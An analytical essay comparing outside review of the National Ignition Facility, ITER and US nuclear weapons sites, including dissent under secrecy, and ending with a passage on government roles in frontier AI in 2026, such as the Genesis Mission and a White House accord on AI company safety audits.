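Some people at the laboratory had known about the problems for about a year. GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000) reports that in September 1998 a deputy to the laser director asked an engineer to investigate. On 10 December the engineer told the laser director that NIF would cost $100 million to $400 million more than planned and finish 12 to 18 months late. The director had the power to act on the warning but told him to keep investigating. By mid-March two dozen senior NIF officials agreed with the engineer. The head of the laboratory had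 just told Congress that the project was on budget, and he did not hear the details until June. The laser director later said he had wanted to "validate" the problems before reporting them.

NIF also had outside reviewers, a group of laser experts called the NIF Council, but the laser director chose its members, prepared its charter and received its reports. Like NASA's advisory panel and the federal safety board for nuclear weapons sites, the council could only advise. Some members described themselves to GAO as "friendly advisers". They gave useful technical advice but did not learn of the overrun for months.

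Congress had also asked for an independent review, and the department hired an engineering firm to do it. The department gave the firm little time and told it not to examine the supporting research, where some of the largest risks lay. Nobody told the firm what the two dozen managers knew. A department official and NIF's project manager then edited the firm's draft, playing down the risks from unfinished research. On 29 March 1999 the firm concluded that NIF was "by far the best managed" government project it had reviewed. The next day the engineer warned the laser director that NIF needed another $300 million.

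These failures support the skeptics, but in both cases the people under review controlled what the reviewers saw or wrote. They did not control GAO, which interviewed staff across the laboratories and published what it found. But GAO began its work after the department had admitted the overrun, so it explained a failure that was already known.

GAO also found a cause that better progress reports could not have fixed. Officials knew the original budget was too low but accepted it because they thought Congress would not pay more. They set aside 15 percent of the construction budget for unexpected costs, although 25 to 35 percent would have been more realistic. To save time, they started building before the research was finished.

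The laser director resigned, the project manager moved to another laboratory, and the department withheld at least $2 million of the university's fee. NIF got a manager with experience of large projects, and the department assigned six full-time staff to oversee the work. The new forecasts were much more accurate. In June 2000 the department expected to finish in 2008 for about $3.3 billion. It finished by early 2009 for $3.5 billion, according to Physics Today's *GAO uncovers more cost overruns and delays at National Ignition Facility* (2010). The scandal seems to have made the estimates more honest, though the extra six years and billion dollars also made the new targets easier to meet.

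### Waiting for ignition

Reviewers found the physics harder to judge than the construction. In 2000 the department expected ignition in 2010. AIP's *Reports Blame Mismanagement for NIF Delay and Cost Overruns* (2000) quotes a task force of the Energy Secretary's advisory board, which harshly criticized the project's managers: "No one gets a passing grade". But both the task force and the NIF Council thought engineers could solve the remaining technical problems, though neither estimated the odds.

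Some scientists at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that NIF had only a 50 percent chance of achieving ignition. A senior manager there wanted to stop at 48 beams, which he thought would be enough for about 80 percent of the experiments the weapons program needed. The Los Alamos scientists knew the subject and did not depend on NIF's managers, but they had a stake in the outcome because the overrun would come out of a budget the laboratories shared.

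NIF's managers moved the target date for completing the ignition experiments to September 2012, but missed it. That December the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that funds NIF, told Congress it was too early to say whether NIF could achieve ignition. In 2016 the agency questioned whether the existing setup would ever achieve it.

On 5 December 2022, NIF's lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to a target, and the fuel released 3.15 megajoules, about one and a half times as much. The lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, so the result was far from what a power plant would need, but it met the goal.

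The reviewers who doubted NIF's schedule were right, but those who doubted that it would ever reach ignition were wrong. The 2016 review may still have been right about the equipment NIF had then, because the laboratory later raised the laser's energy and improved the capsules. NIF would almost certainly have failed to reach ignition if the department had stopped at 48 beams, a quarter of the full number. A reviewer with the power to cancel a bad project can also cancel one that would have succeeded. This drawback is serious when the main danger is wasted money, but much less so when people could be hurt.

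### Seven members and one machine

ITER is building a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold very hot gas while its atoms fuse. The European Union pays almost half the construction cost, and China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States share the rest equally, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

All seven ITER members want their industries to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so they divided up the parts. Science (2014) reported that six countries were making the superconducting cable, and that Korea and Europe were each making part of the main vessel. Each member's own agency places the contracts. The central ITER Organization designs the machine and sets technical standards, but it does not control the agencies' money. Agencies that disliked one of the organization's decisions sometimes lobbied the ITER Council, which is made up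 of the members and acted only when all seven agreed.

ITER therefore has one goal but weak central direction. Unlike the Human Genome Project's main funders, it cannot easily exclude a partner that breaks the rules, because that partner may be building part of its vessel.

The ITER agreement requires a management assessment every two years. William Madia, a former director of two US national laboratories, led the third, in 2013, with two other Americans. The assessors warned that the project "could drift out of control", according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). They wanted a new director-general, fewer senior managers and a realistic schedule. Fusion Power Associates' *ITER Council Focuses on Management* (2014) reports that they also recommended "instilling a Nuclear Safety Culture".

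ITER publicly acknowledged that the assessment had found schedule delays and a need for management changes. But the council let only its own members and a few senior managers read the report. The council's chairman, Robert Iotti, told *Science* that people unfamiliar with the ITER agreement might take the report to mean that the project was a major failure. Someone then leaked the summary to the *New Yorker*, which published it.

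An Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011 with little effect. This time the council accepted every recommendation. It did so on 13 February 2014, before the leak, so publicity cannot explain the decision but may have made it harder to reverse. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who led the subcommittee that funds the Energy Department, added to the pressure that spring by threatening to delete the $150 million requested for ITER.

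The results came slowly. The assessors had urged the council to replace the director-general, Osamu Motojima, sooner than planned, but the council did not appoint Bernard Bigot until March 2015, according to Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union*. Motojima's term was due to end only about three months later.

ITER also remained reluctant to report bad news. In February 2017 Bigot told US officials that progress was "on schedule", but a vessel section due by the end of that year was not ready until April 2020. By June 2022 an internal estimate put the delay at about 35 months, but ITER's website still gave December 2025 as the date for switching on the machine. The journalist Charles Seife obtained the figures only by suing under the US Freedom of Information Act, according to his Scientific American article *World’s Largest Fusion Project Is in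 Big Trouble, New Documents Reveal*. ITER's head of communications, Laban Coblentz, had refused to release the estimate, saying it was out of date.

Project leaders had warned in 2020 that they could not meet the 2025 date, according to Physics Today's *ITER appears unstoppable despite recent setbacks*. Outsiders therefore knew to expect a delay, but they could not learn how long it would be. The 2013 assessment had changed ITER's leadership more than its practices.

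### The French regulator's hold

ITER needs a license from France's nuclear regulator, known as ASN until 2025 and now as ASNR. In 2013 the regulator set a "hold point" that forbids ITER from welding the sections of its vessel together without permission, because the welding would be practically irreversible. ITER asked for permission in February 2021, and the regulator refused in January 2022.

Perrier (2022), the head of ITER's safety and quality department, set out the regulator's concerns in *Tokamak assembly hold point*, an article for ITER's website. The regulator wanted better evidence that the concrete slab under the building could bear the load in extreme conditions, and that radiation would stay at safe levels wherever people worked. It also wanted more analysis of the welding, because the first two vessel sections did not fit together exactly. The first two concerns conflict, since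 extra shielding would protect staff but put more weight on the slab.

Perrier described the misfit as limited and expected to deal with it by adjusting the welding robots. He wrote that the refusal had not yet delayed assembly. In May 2022 ITER lowered the first section into place. That November it decided to remove the section for repairs. Cooling pipes on the vessel's thermal shields had also corroded and cracked, and ITER had to remove about 20 kilometers of them. In its report for 2022, ASN criticized "a lack of safety culture" in ITER's handling of some manufacturing faults, including the misfit.

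If the regulator had given its approval, ITER might have welded together sections that it later decided to repair. This is strong evidence that outside review can change what a program does, though the regulator did not find every fault itself.

ITER thought the regulator was being too strict. Coblentz told Scientific American that the dispute came from "excessive conservatism" and suggested running the machine at low power first to measure the radiation. Pietro Barabaschi, who succeeded Bigot in 2022, was more conciliatory. According to Fusion for Energy's *Addressing ITER's great challenges*, he told the European Parliament that ITER had lost the trust of the French authorities.

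In 2024 ITER adopted a new plan, similar to Coblentz's suggestion, to operate in phases and use what it learns in each to show that the next is safe. The first fusion experiments should take place in 2035 and use only deuterium, a non-radioactive form of hydrogen. ASN thought this approach suited an experimental machine but warned that ITER might finish one phase and be unable to show that the next was safe.

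The regulator has also relaxed some rules. In April 2026 it exempted ITER's vacuum vessel from French and European requirements for pressure equipment, as Nuclear News' *ITER vacuum vessel exempted from fission-based regulation* (2026) reports. Those requirements suit conventional reactors, where most of the stress on the vessel comes from pressure, but in ITER it comes mostly from electromagnetic forces. ASNR still oversees the vessel's design and manufacture.

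By late November 2026 ITER had installed seven of the nine modules in the machine's core and was about six months ahead of its 2024 schedule, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026). The hold on welding was still in force at the end of 2025, and ITER planned to apply again in 2026. In its report for 2025, ASNR wrote that ITER was not paying enough attention to the combined effect of its many design changes.

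ITER can keep installing modules because it has changed the order of the work. It had planned to weld the sections in groups of three, but slides by Becoulet show that it now intends to weld all nine at the same time. The new order is efficient, but it would make a second refusal more disruptive. If the regulator finds a fault in one section, ITER may have to lift out a 1,100-tonne module that has others on both sides.

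### What ITER's staff said

Claessens (2022), a former head of communications at ITER, alleged that it had silenced or dismissed people who spoke openly. He went public only after retiring, and wrote that most of his thousand colleagues would stay silent "for fear of reprisals".

People also complained about Fusion for Energy, the EU agency that supplies Europe's share of ITER. An employee died by suicide in May 2021. The European Parliament's budgetary control committee later held a special meeting about problems at the agency, according to the staff union Renouveau & Démocratie (2024). Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn't clear* reports that the agency's executives promised to hire more people and provide counseling.

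Barabaschi conceded part of the criticism, though not the alleged reprisals, when he told the European Parliament that an overoptimistic schedule and unachievable goals had left ITER's staff unmotivated. None of this shows that managers suppressed a particular safety warning, but if Claessens was right, the regulator could not count on staff to report faults that its inspectors had missed.

### Reviewers compared by their powers

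The table compares reviewers of the two projects by what they could do and what followed.

| Reviewer | Power | What changed | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIF Council | Advice to the director who chose it | Some technical decisions | Called the schedule unrealistic a month after the public admission |
| Contractor reviewing NIF | A report that the department and laboratory could edit | Nothing | Praised NIF five months before the admission |
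| GAO | Interviews, records and public reports | Congress learned who had withheld the news | Eleven months after the admission |
| Madia's team at ITER | Recommendations to the council | New leadership and an action plan | More than a year |
| US Congress | Money | A new budget and schedule for NIF | About a year |
| French regulator | Can forbid welding | No welding, then a phased safety plan | Immediate for the welding, more than two years for the plan |

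The regulator got the quickest result because ITER needed its permission to go ahead with the welding. The other reviewers had to persuade someone else to act. The burden of proof also rests on ITER, whereas with Columbia it fell on the worried engineers.

Funders seem just as powerful, but they are often reluctant to carry out their threats. In September 1999 a congressional committee told the Energy Department to produce a new plan for NIF by June 2000 or prepare to end the project. The department sent an "interim" plan that lacked details and sent no plan for ending the project, and NIF survived. Funders may also act too late. A committee of the European Parliament recommended withholding approval of Fusion for Energy's 2014 accounts until ITER had a revised schedule (Fusion for Energy, *European Parliament Budgetary Control Committee postpones discharge awaiting ITER Project Revised Schedule*),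 but the agency had already spent the money.

ITER's divided structure also limits its auditors. GAO could examine the US share, and it found that the Energy Department could not set a firm budget for that share, partly because the international schedule was unreliable. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026) reports that the European Court of Auditors warned in October 2025 that Europe's share of the cost had risen by €4.2 billion to €25.8 billion. Neither auditor could order the international organization to act.

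The French regulator's power to stop work has limits too. Its job is to protect people and the environment, so it could not have objected to ITER merely because the project was late or expensive. It also depends on honest records. In March 2023 the regulator found that someone had falsified the qualifications of certain welders. ITER banned the company that had supplied them, and the regulator made ITER trace the company's work.

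### Late machines and dangerous ones

Almost everything that reviewers criticized at NIF concerned costs and schedules. GAO's account shows that the laser director held back news of an overrun, but not that he held back news of a hazard, though he might have. ITER's delays have also cost governments a great deal of money without injuring the public, but the machine has not yet run.

ITER will be hazardous once it operates with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. A fusion machine cannot have a runaway chain reaction like the one at Chernobyl, but tritium can escape, and the neutrons from fusion make the surrounding structure radioactive. The dispute over shielding therefore matters more for safety than the missed dates do. ITER's good record so far is weak evidence of how safely it will run, because it has not yet used tritium.

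Private companies now hope to build fusion power plants, and regulators are deciding how strictly to regulate them. In 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission chose to regulate fusion machines under its rules for radioactive materials, which also cover particle accelerators, rather than as nuclear reactors. It later proposed detailed rules and took comments on them until 27 May 2026. Britain also regulates fusion like other uses of radioactive material outside the nuclear industry. Feore reports that the European Commission wants a full legal and financial framework in place by 2034.

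Lighter rules are reasonable if the hazards are smaller, but the hazards will vary from machine to machine. A machine that holds very little tritium should not need as much scrutiny as ITER, while a large power plant might need more. Regulators will have to judge each design before anyone has operated a plant like it, as the French regulator has had to do with ITER.

The US government is leaving much of the construction to these companies. The Energy Department's October 2025 fusion roadmap plans research facilities that would help companies expand in the 2030s, but it doesn't commit the government to a specific level of funding. This approach is closer to a broad program than NIF or ITER, and a company that fails will lose its investors' money as well as any public support. But outsiders may find it harder to get information about the companies' work. Seife could sue for ITER's schedule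 because the US government had a copy. A company can keep its internal estimates to itself, so the licensing authority may be the only outsider that can demand its safety data.

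## Does dissent survive secrecy? Nuclear weapons programs

Nuclear weapons programs are even harder to examine from outside than private fusion companies, because revealing much of their work is a crime. Most of their critics therefore have to be insiders. Some people think secrecy helps those critics, because staff with clearances can speak frankly without rivals or reporters hearing them, and managers can admit mistakes without embarrassing the program in public. Others think secrecy weakens dissent, because objectors may lack the facts, may not know who agrees with them, and have nobody outside to appeal to.

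### Los Alamos and Oak Ridge

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, offers evidence for both views. Scientists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, discussed technical problems fairly openly among themselves. Elsewhere the Army compartmentalized the work, telling people only what they needed to know for their own jobs. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, the microbiologist Howard Gest recalls working as a young chemist at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project produced uranium. The local newspaper wrote that ordinary workers saw huge quantities of material going into the plants "but nothing coming out".

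This ignorance could be dangerous, because too much enriched uranium in one place can start a chain reaction, and water makes one more likely. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled that when he visited Oak Ridge from Los Alamos, staff were moving uranium solution around without knowing the danger. Officials told him not to explain it to the staff. He answered, as colleagues had advised, that Los Alamos could not be responsible for the plant's safety unless the staff knew, and the officials relented.

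Feynman's story suggests that open discussion at Los Alamos enabled people there to recognize a hazard that compartmentalization had hidden from the workers most exposed to it. But an accident at Oak Ridge would have delayed the bomb, so the Army had its own reason to listen. It was much less receptive to scientists who questioned how the government planned to use the weapon.

### The Franck Report and Szilard's petition

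In June 1945, a month after Germany's surrender, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory argued in *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) against using the bomb on Japan without warning. They proposed demonstrating it to representatives of other countries in a desert or on a barren island. They thought a surprise attack would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control nuclear weapons. Without an agreement, they expected other nations to catch up with the United States in eight to ten years. They wrote that secrecy had left them among the few who knew of a danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware".

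The argument got a hearing. Four leading project scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, served on a panel advising the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials considering the bomb's use. On 16 June the Science Panel (1945) recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it. The panel reported that scientists disagreed about a demonstration, but said it could think of none likely to end the war. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Interim Committee agreed with the panel on 21 June and favored using the bomb as soon as possible, without warning.

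A secret program can therefore consider an unwelcome argument quickly. But the Chicago scientists had to rely on a panel of the project's own leaders to represent them. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the Navy, had better access. He dissented from the Interim Committee's advice to give no warning, and Gest recounts that Bard got a meeting with President Truman to argue that an invasion of Japan was unnecessary.

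Leo Szilard, one of the seven Chicago scientists, had drafted Albert Einstein's 1939 letter, which helped persuade President Roosevelt to start work on the bomb. When the authorities suddenly banned telephone calls from Chicago and Oak Ridge to Los Alamos, Szilard guessed that a test was near and began a petition. His final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), asked Truman not to use the bomb unless the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them.

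Gest, who signed at Oak Ridge, later found about 152 signatures on three versions of the petition in the National Archives. None of them came from Los Alamos, where Oppenheimer had talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating it. Los Alamos had the freest technical discussion of the laboratories but apparently less open debate about what the bomb was for.

Szilard's colleagues persuaded him to use official channels. On 19 July he gave the petition to Arthur Compton, a member of the advisory panel. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who sent it on 25 July to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. The petition reached the office of Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, on 1 August, and an assistant put it in a secret file. Truman, who was still abroad, never saw it. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August.

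The Nuclear Museum attributes the delay to Groves, who thought such meddling would undermine the project and its secrecy. A 1946 War Department memorandum gave a different justification: officials had already settled the question, and scientists had been able to express their views through the panel. Gest doubts the petition would have changed the decision, because the project had too much momentum by then. Still, Szilard needed the official channel to deliver the petition, and it failed to do so.

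Nichols also gave Groves a misleading account of a poll of scientists in Chicago. In the poll, 15 percent wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was most effective militarily. Another 46 percent wanted a military demonstration in Japan, followed by a new chance to surrender before full use. Nichols added the two groups together and told Groves that the results generally supported the existing plans, but those plans did not include the new chance to surrender that the larger group wanted. Including scientists who preferred a demonstration in the United States, 72 percent wanted a demonstration and another chance for Japan to surrender. The scientists could not correct Nichols's letter because it was secret.

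Secrecy still hid the disagreement after the war. In January 1946 Eugene Rabinowitch, who had drafted the Franck Report, asked for permission to publish it. *The Uncensored Franck Report (1945-1946)*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012), lists eight changes that the project's censors required. Some removed references to thorium, a possible source of bomb material, but others were purely political. The censors blacked out one sentence so heavily that Wellerstein could read it only in an original copy. In it, the scientists seem to warn that other nations might regard the United States "as a nascent Germany", although Wellerstein is not certain of the word "nascent".

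Groves also had Szilard's petition reclassified as secret. An officer who wrote to Szilard about it guessed that readers might otherwise conclude there had been "some dissension in the project". The government did not release the petition until 1958. Because the petition contained no technical secrets, its classification is strong evidence that officials used secrecy to protect the project's reputation as well as its technology.

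### Pressure on objectors

While Szilard was circulating his petition, Groves was collecting information about him. On 4 July 1945, Groves asked Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's science adviser, what he and Szilard had discussed in 1943. *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* (Dannen, 1995) explains that Groves could have charged Szilard under the Espionage Act if Szilard had revealed secrets. Cherwell replied that Szilard's security had been "good to the point of brusqueness". Szilard had refused to discuss one technical question and complained that the project's compartmentalization went too far.

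The Army's files also contain two lists that sort the petition's Chicago signers into "Important" and "Not Important" and give the dates when many left the project. In notes on the petition, Dannen concludes that officials used the lists for retaliation. That is plausible, but the lists do not show what officials did with them, and many scientists would have left after the war anyway.

The best-known person to be punished was Oppenheimer, who had supported the government's position in 1945. In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that succeeded the Manhattan Project, revoked his security clearance. The case concerned his past communist associations, but also his advice against a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. Advisers who lose their clearance lose access to the facts they need, and former colleagues may not discuss the work with them. An agency that can punish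 advice this way may get less honest advice from everyone else.

### Weapons plants that regulated themselves

Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, partly because the same agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over regulating civilian plants. The weapons plants, which the Department of Energy later ran, continued to regulate themselves. The Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) argues that the government had shielded these plants from independent oversight to maximize production, and that workers, neighbors and the environment suffered serious harm as a result.

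Secrecy can also stop an organization from learning from its own mistakes. The political scientist Scott Sagan used archives to test high reliability theory and normal accident theory against the history of US nuclear weapons. He thought secrecy and loyalty to the organization had hindered learning from near-misses. Supporters of high reliability theory can reply that no American weapon has caused an accidental nuclear explosion, although outsiders cannot count near-misses that remain secret.

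In 1988, after revelations of unsafe operations at the weapons plants, Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB). The president nominates its five members and the Senate confirms them. The board is in the executive branch but outside the Energy Department. It cannot fine the department or halt its work. Its main tool is a formal recommendation, which the secretary of energy must answer publicly but may reject. By law, the department must give the board "prompt and unfettered access" to the people, places and information it needs. In principle, this gives workers in a secret program an outsider they can talk to without breaking the law.

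### Walter Tamosaitis and Hanford

The board investigated the treatment of dissenters at Hanford, a site in Washington state that had made plutonium for weapons. Bechtel National began building a plant there in 2001 to turn much of the site's 56 million gallons of radioactive waste into glass.

On 1 July 2010 Walter Tamosaitis, an engineering manager with the subcontractor URS, told the project's managers that he was worried about how well the plant's vessels would mix the waste, and the next day he was off the project. EHS Today's *Safety Board Says Hanford Site Has 'Atmosphere Adverse' to Safety* (2011) reports that Tamosaitis had questioned whether Bechtel had met a milestone that earned it a multimillion-dollar bonus. The main contractors for Naval Reactors receive no bonuses, so they have less reason to resent an engineer who reopens a question.

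Tamosaitis wrote to the board two weeks later. The board's investigators interviewed 45 witnesses and examined more than 30,000 pages of documents. DNFSB's *Safety Culture at the Waste Treatment and Immobilization Plant* (2011) found that managers at the department and its contractors discouraged technical dissent, especially when it threatened the schedule or budget. Several witnesses said that raising expensive safety issues would hurt a person's career. Tamosaitis was by then working in a basement cubicle with nothing meaningful to do, and one senior safety expert expected to be removed next.

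The board did not decide whether URS had illegally retaliated against him. It found that people on the project already knew about the technical problems he had raised, so removing him did not hide them. The harm came from what his colleagues concluded would happen to them if they spoke up.

The board gave two examples of important information that moved too slowly. The first was about how fast radioactive particles settle out of the air after an accident. The department told the project to assume a speed of 1 centimeter per second, but a Bechtel study in July 2009 found that the correct figure for Hanford was 0.1 to 0.3. More particles can reach the public when they settle more slowly, so the department's figure could understate how serious an accident would be. The department's chief of nuclear safety testified that he had not received the study. In the fall of 2010 he hired a consultant,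 who reached the same answer.

An expert who testified at a public hearing that October would not defend the department's figure. Senior department officials rebuked the expert afterward, though witnesses disagreed about exactly what the officials said. The expert later testified that the department was fully aware of the 2009 study by the time of the hearing.

The second example was a report completed in August 2010, which found that plutonium particles in the waste might be larger than the plant's designers had assumed, so an accidental chain reaction might be possible. The project did not review the report until February 2011. Another contractor then stopped work on the affected tanks.

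The department's own safety office had also examined the project. It found that some employees feared retaliation but most did not, and it judged the formal procedures for raising concerns to be generally effective. But managers had escorted employees to the interviews. The board took sworn testimony in closed hearings, where witnesses probably felt freer to talk. The board could not determine how common the fear was, because it did not survey a representative sample of the staff.

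Hanford also shows that secrecy is not the only obstacle to dissent. Pressure over cost and schedule discouraged people from speaking even though the board could hold a public hearing about the plant. The relative openness did help Tamosaitis get his complaint examined and the findings published.

The board asked the secretary of energy to take personal charge of improving the project's safety culture. It closed the recommendation in July 2019, when its chairman wrote that the department had adequately addressed the underlying causes, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2019). That judgment is more credible because it came from outside the department, but it took eight years.

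### The board in 2026

The board can help dissenters only if it has access to the same information they do. In 2018 the department issued an order in which it tried to give itself the power to decide what access the board needed. Congress then changed the law to limit refusals, and the two agencies signed an agreement in 2022. In July 2025 the board told Congress that the department had refused none of its requests in the previous six months (DNFSB, 2025).

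But a year later, in July 2026, DNFSB (2026) reported eight explicit refusals in six months and called its difficulties in getting access "the most significant in its history". Many other requests had gone unanswered.

Some of the refusals followed a 10 March 2026 memorandum in which two senior department officials told local offices not to give the board drafts of safety rules or other internal deliberations. Staff who thought a request might exceed the board's authority were to withhold the information and refer the matter to headquarters. The officials argued that the board is only an advisory body, that many buildings at weapons sites are outside its jurisdiction, and that Congress had excluded the safety of the weapons themselves from the board's work.

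In an April letter, DNFSB (2026) replied that the next sentence of the same law entitles it to any information about weapons that it needs for its own work. It added that Congress amended the law in 2020 to confirm the board's access to internal deliberations, while forbidding the board to publish them. The department is right that the board cannot give orders, but the board seems to have the better argument on access to drafts, because Congress would not have needed to forbid it to publish documents it could not see. The memorandum also lets the officials under review decide what their reviewer may see, which is how the outside review of the National Ignition Facility went wrong.

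The refusals have already stopped some safety work. The board could not complete a review of electrical testers at Pantex, the Texas plant where workers assemble and take apart nuclear weapons. A faulty tester could send stray electricity into a nuclear explosive. The department paused its cooperation in March while it considered whether the board had jurisdiction over the review. It also missed an April deadline to respond to a separate investigation at Pantex, which began with workers' complaints about quality checks on safety components.

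At the Nevada site, the department stopped sending the board regular safety reports in January and then resumed them with parts blacked out. Neugeboren (2026) reports in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board has also had trouble getting schedules of highly hazardous activities there.

The department is trying to produce more plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. An August 2025 plan for this effort included reducing some safety requirements. The board asked for a draft of the resulting action plan by October 2025 and still did not have it in July 2026. Other programs face similar schedule pressure, but here few outsiders are allowed to know which safety requirements managers propose to reduce.

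The board has also not had all five members since before the Covid-19 pandemic, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). It lost its quorum of three in January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. Patricia Lee became the only remaining member that October, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025). GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) warned that the board's authority would be limited with one member. The Spokesman-Review explains that the board would lose the power to issue formal recommendations after a year without a quorum, and that year ended in January 2026. The president can therefore weaken the board by leaving its seats empty, without changing the law.

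The public now sees less of the board's work too. Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops* reports that in the summer of 2026 the board stopped posting its inspectors' weekly and monthly reports while it worked with the department on how to review them for sensitive information.

Even so, the board can find problems and tell Congress about them. Horwath (2026), in *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos*, describes the board's warning about a June fire at the laboratory's plutonium plant. It started in a glove box, a sealed cabinet for handling radioactive material. The board counted it as the fourth preventable fire of this kind since 2023. Most of the plant's glove boxes lack the required automatic fire suppression.

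In August 2026 the department announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 of its operating rules and canceled four. The department says the changes replace procedural compliance with accountability for results. In a November letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers asked the department's inspector general to investigate whether the changes weaken safety. They said the new rules eliminate standardized reporting of incidents and injuries. If they are right, even a fully staffed board would find it harder to notice a pattern like the four fires at Los Alamos.

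## How governments take part in frontier AI in late 2026

Governments take part in frontier AI mainly as funders, customers, testers and regulators, and each role gives them different powers over safety. Private companies build the most capable models, and the US government has not set up the single national project that some people propose. The US Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons plants, leads a large government effort to use AI in science.

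### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition (*Launching the Genesis Mission*, Federal Register, 2025). The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) names Apollo as the inspiration. According to McKenzie (2025), the goal is to make American scientists and engineers twice as productive, and their work twice as influential, within ten years.

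Genesis is a broad program, despite these comparisons. In July 2026 the Department of Energy chose 278 projects after a merit review. Universities lead 168 of them, government laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four, according to the department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). By November it had 297 projects at 369 institutions, working on 33 scientific challenges. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists among them a computer model of a fusion machine, new enzymes and microchips for use in space. These projects share no end product, and one can fail without stopping the others.

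The order's deadlines include 60 days for the department to list at least 20 challenges and 270 days to try to demonstrate its computing platform on one of them. These are administrative steps, and missing one would do little damage. The ten-year goal is also too vague to create much schedule pressure, because scientists have no agreed way to measure productivity.

Genesis's equipment is more centralized. The energy secretary runs a shared platform that connects supercomputers, scientific data and AI tools. Partners have supplied $2.5 billion in AI tools and computing, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). A shared platform saves money, but a fault in it could spread to many projects at once, much as live anthrax spread from one supplier, Dugway, to many laboratories.

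The order's safeguards mostly protect the research from theft and spying. They cover classified information, cybersecurity, export controls and the vetting of users. The order does not require tests of the AI models for dangerous abilities, and it does not provide for outside safety review. The energy secretary must report to the president every year on the platform's capabilities, users and scientific results, but the required topics do not include accidents or hazards.

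This omission may matter little for a project that simulates the electric grid, but it matters more in biology because the order also requires the department to look for robotic laboratories that could run experiments under AI direction. Other rules still apply, including the July 2026 policy on federally funded dangerous biological research. LawAI, a group that studies AI law, sees Genesis as an opportunity to modernize oversight of research that people could use for good or harm.

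Genesis has also revived a complaint biologists made about the Human Genome Project, that a favored program would take money from other research. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, the official in charge, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis.

The order calls for training scientific models, but it gives the department no authority over how companies build their most capable systems. Genesis is therefore weak evidence about how a government would run a frontier AI project.

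### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence directly with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. The name is misleading because the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord's four layers of checks:

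- controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses them
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all the others

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) that the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January as well. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline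 for finishing their work.

A deadline for hiring an auditor is unlikely to make anyone skip a safety check, and outsiders can easily verify whether a company has met it. But a company could meet it by hiring a friendly or inexperienced auditor. The laser director at the National Ignition Facility chose his own reviewers, and they did not learn of the overrun for months. Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, which sends its reports to a committee of the company's board. Mascellino's account does not mention any duty to publish them.

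The pledges are voluntary. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted, however, that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

The White House AI task force is a government body, so it is independent of the companies, but safety is only part of its job. It must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days and is also supposed to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the task force will consult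 consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies.

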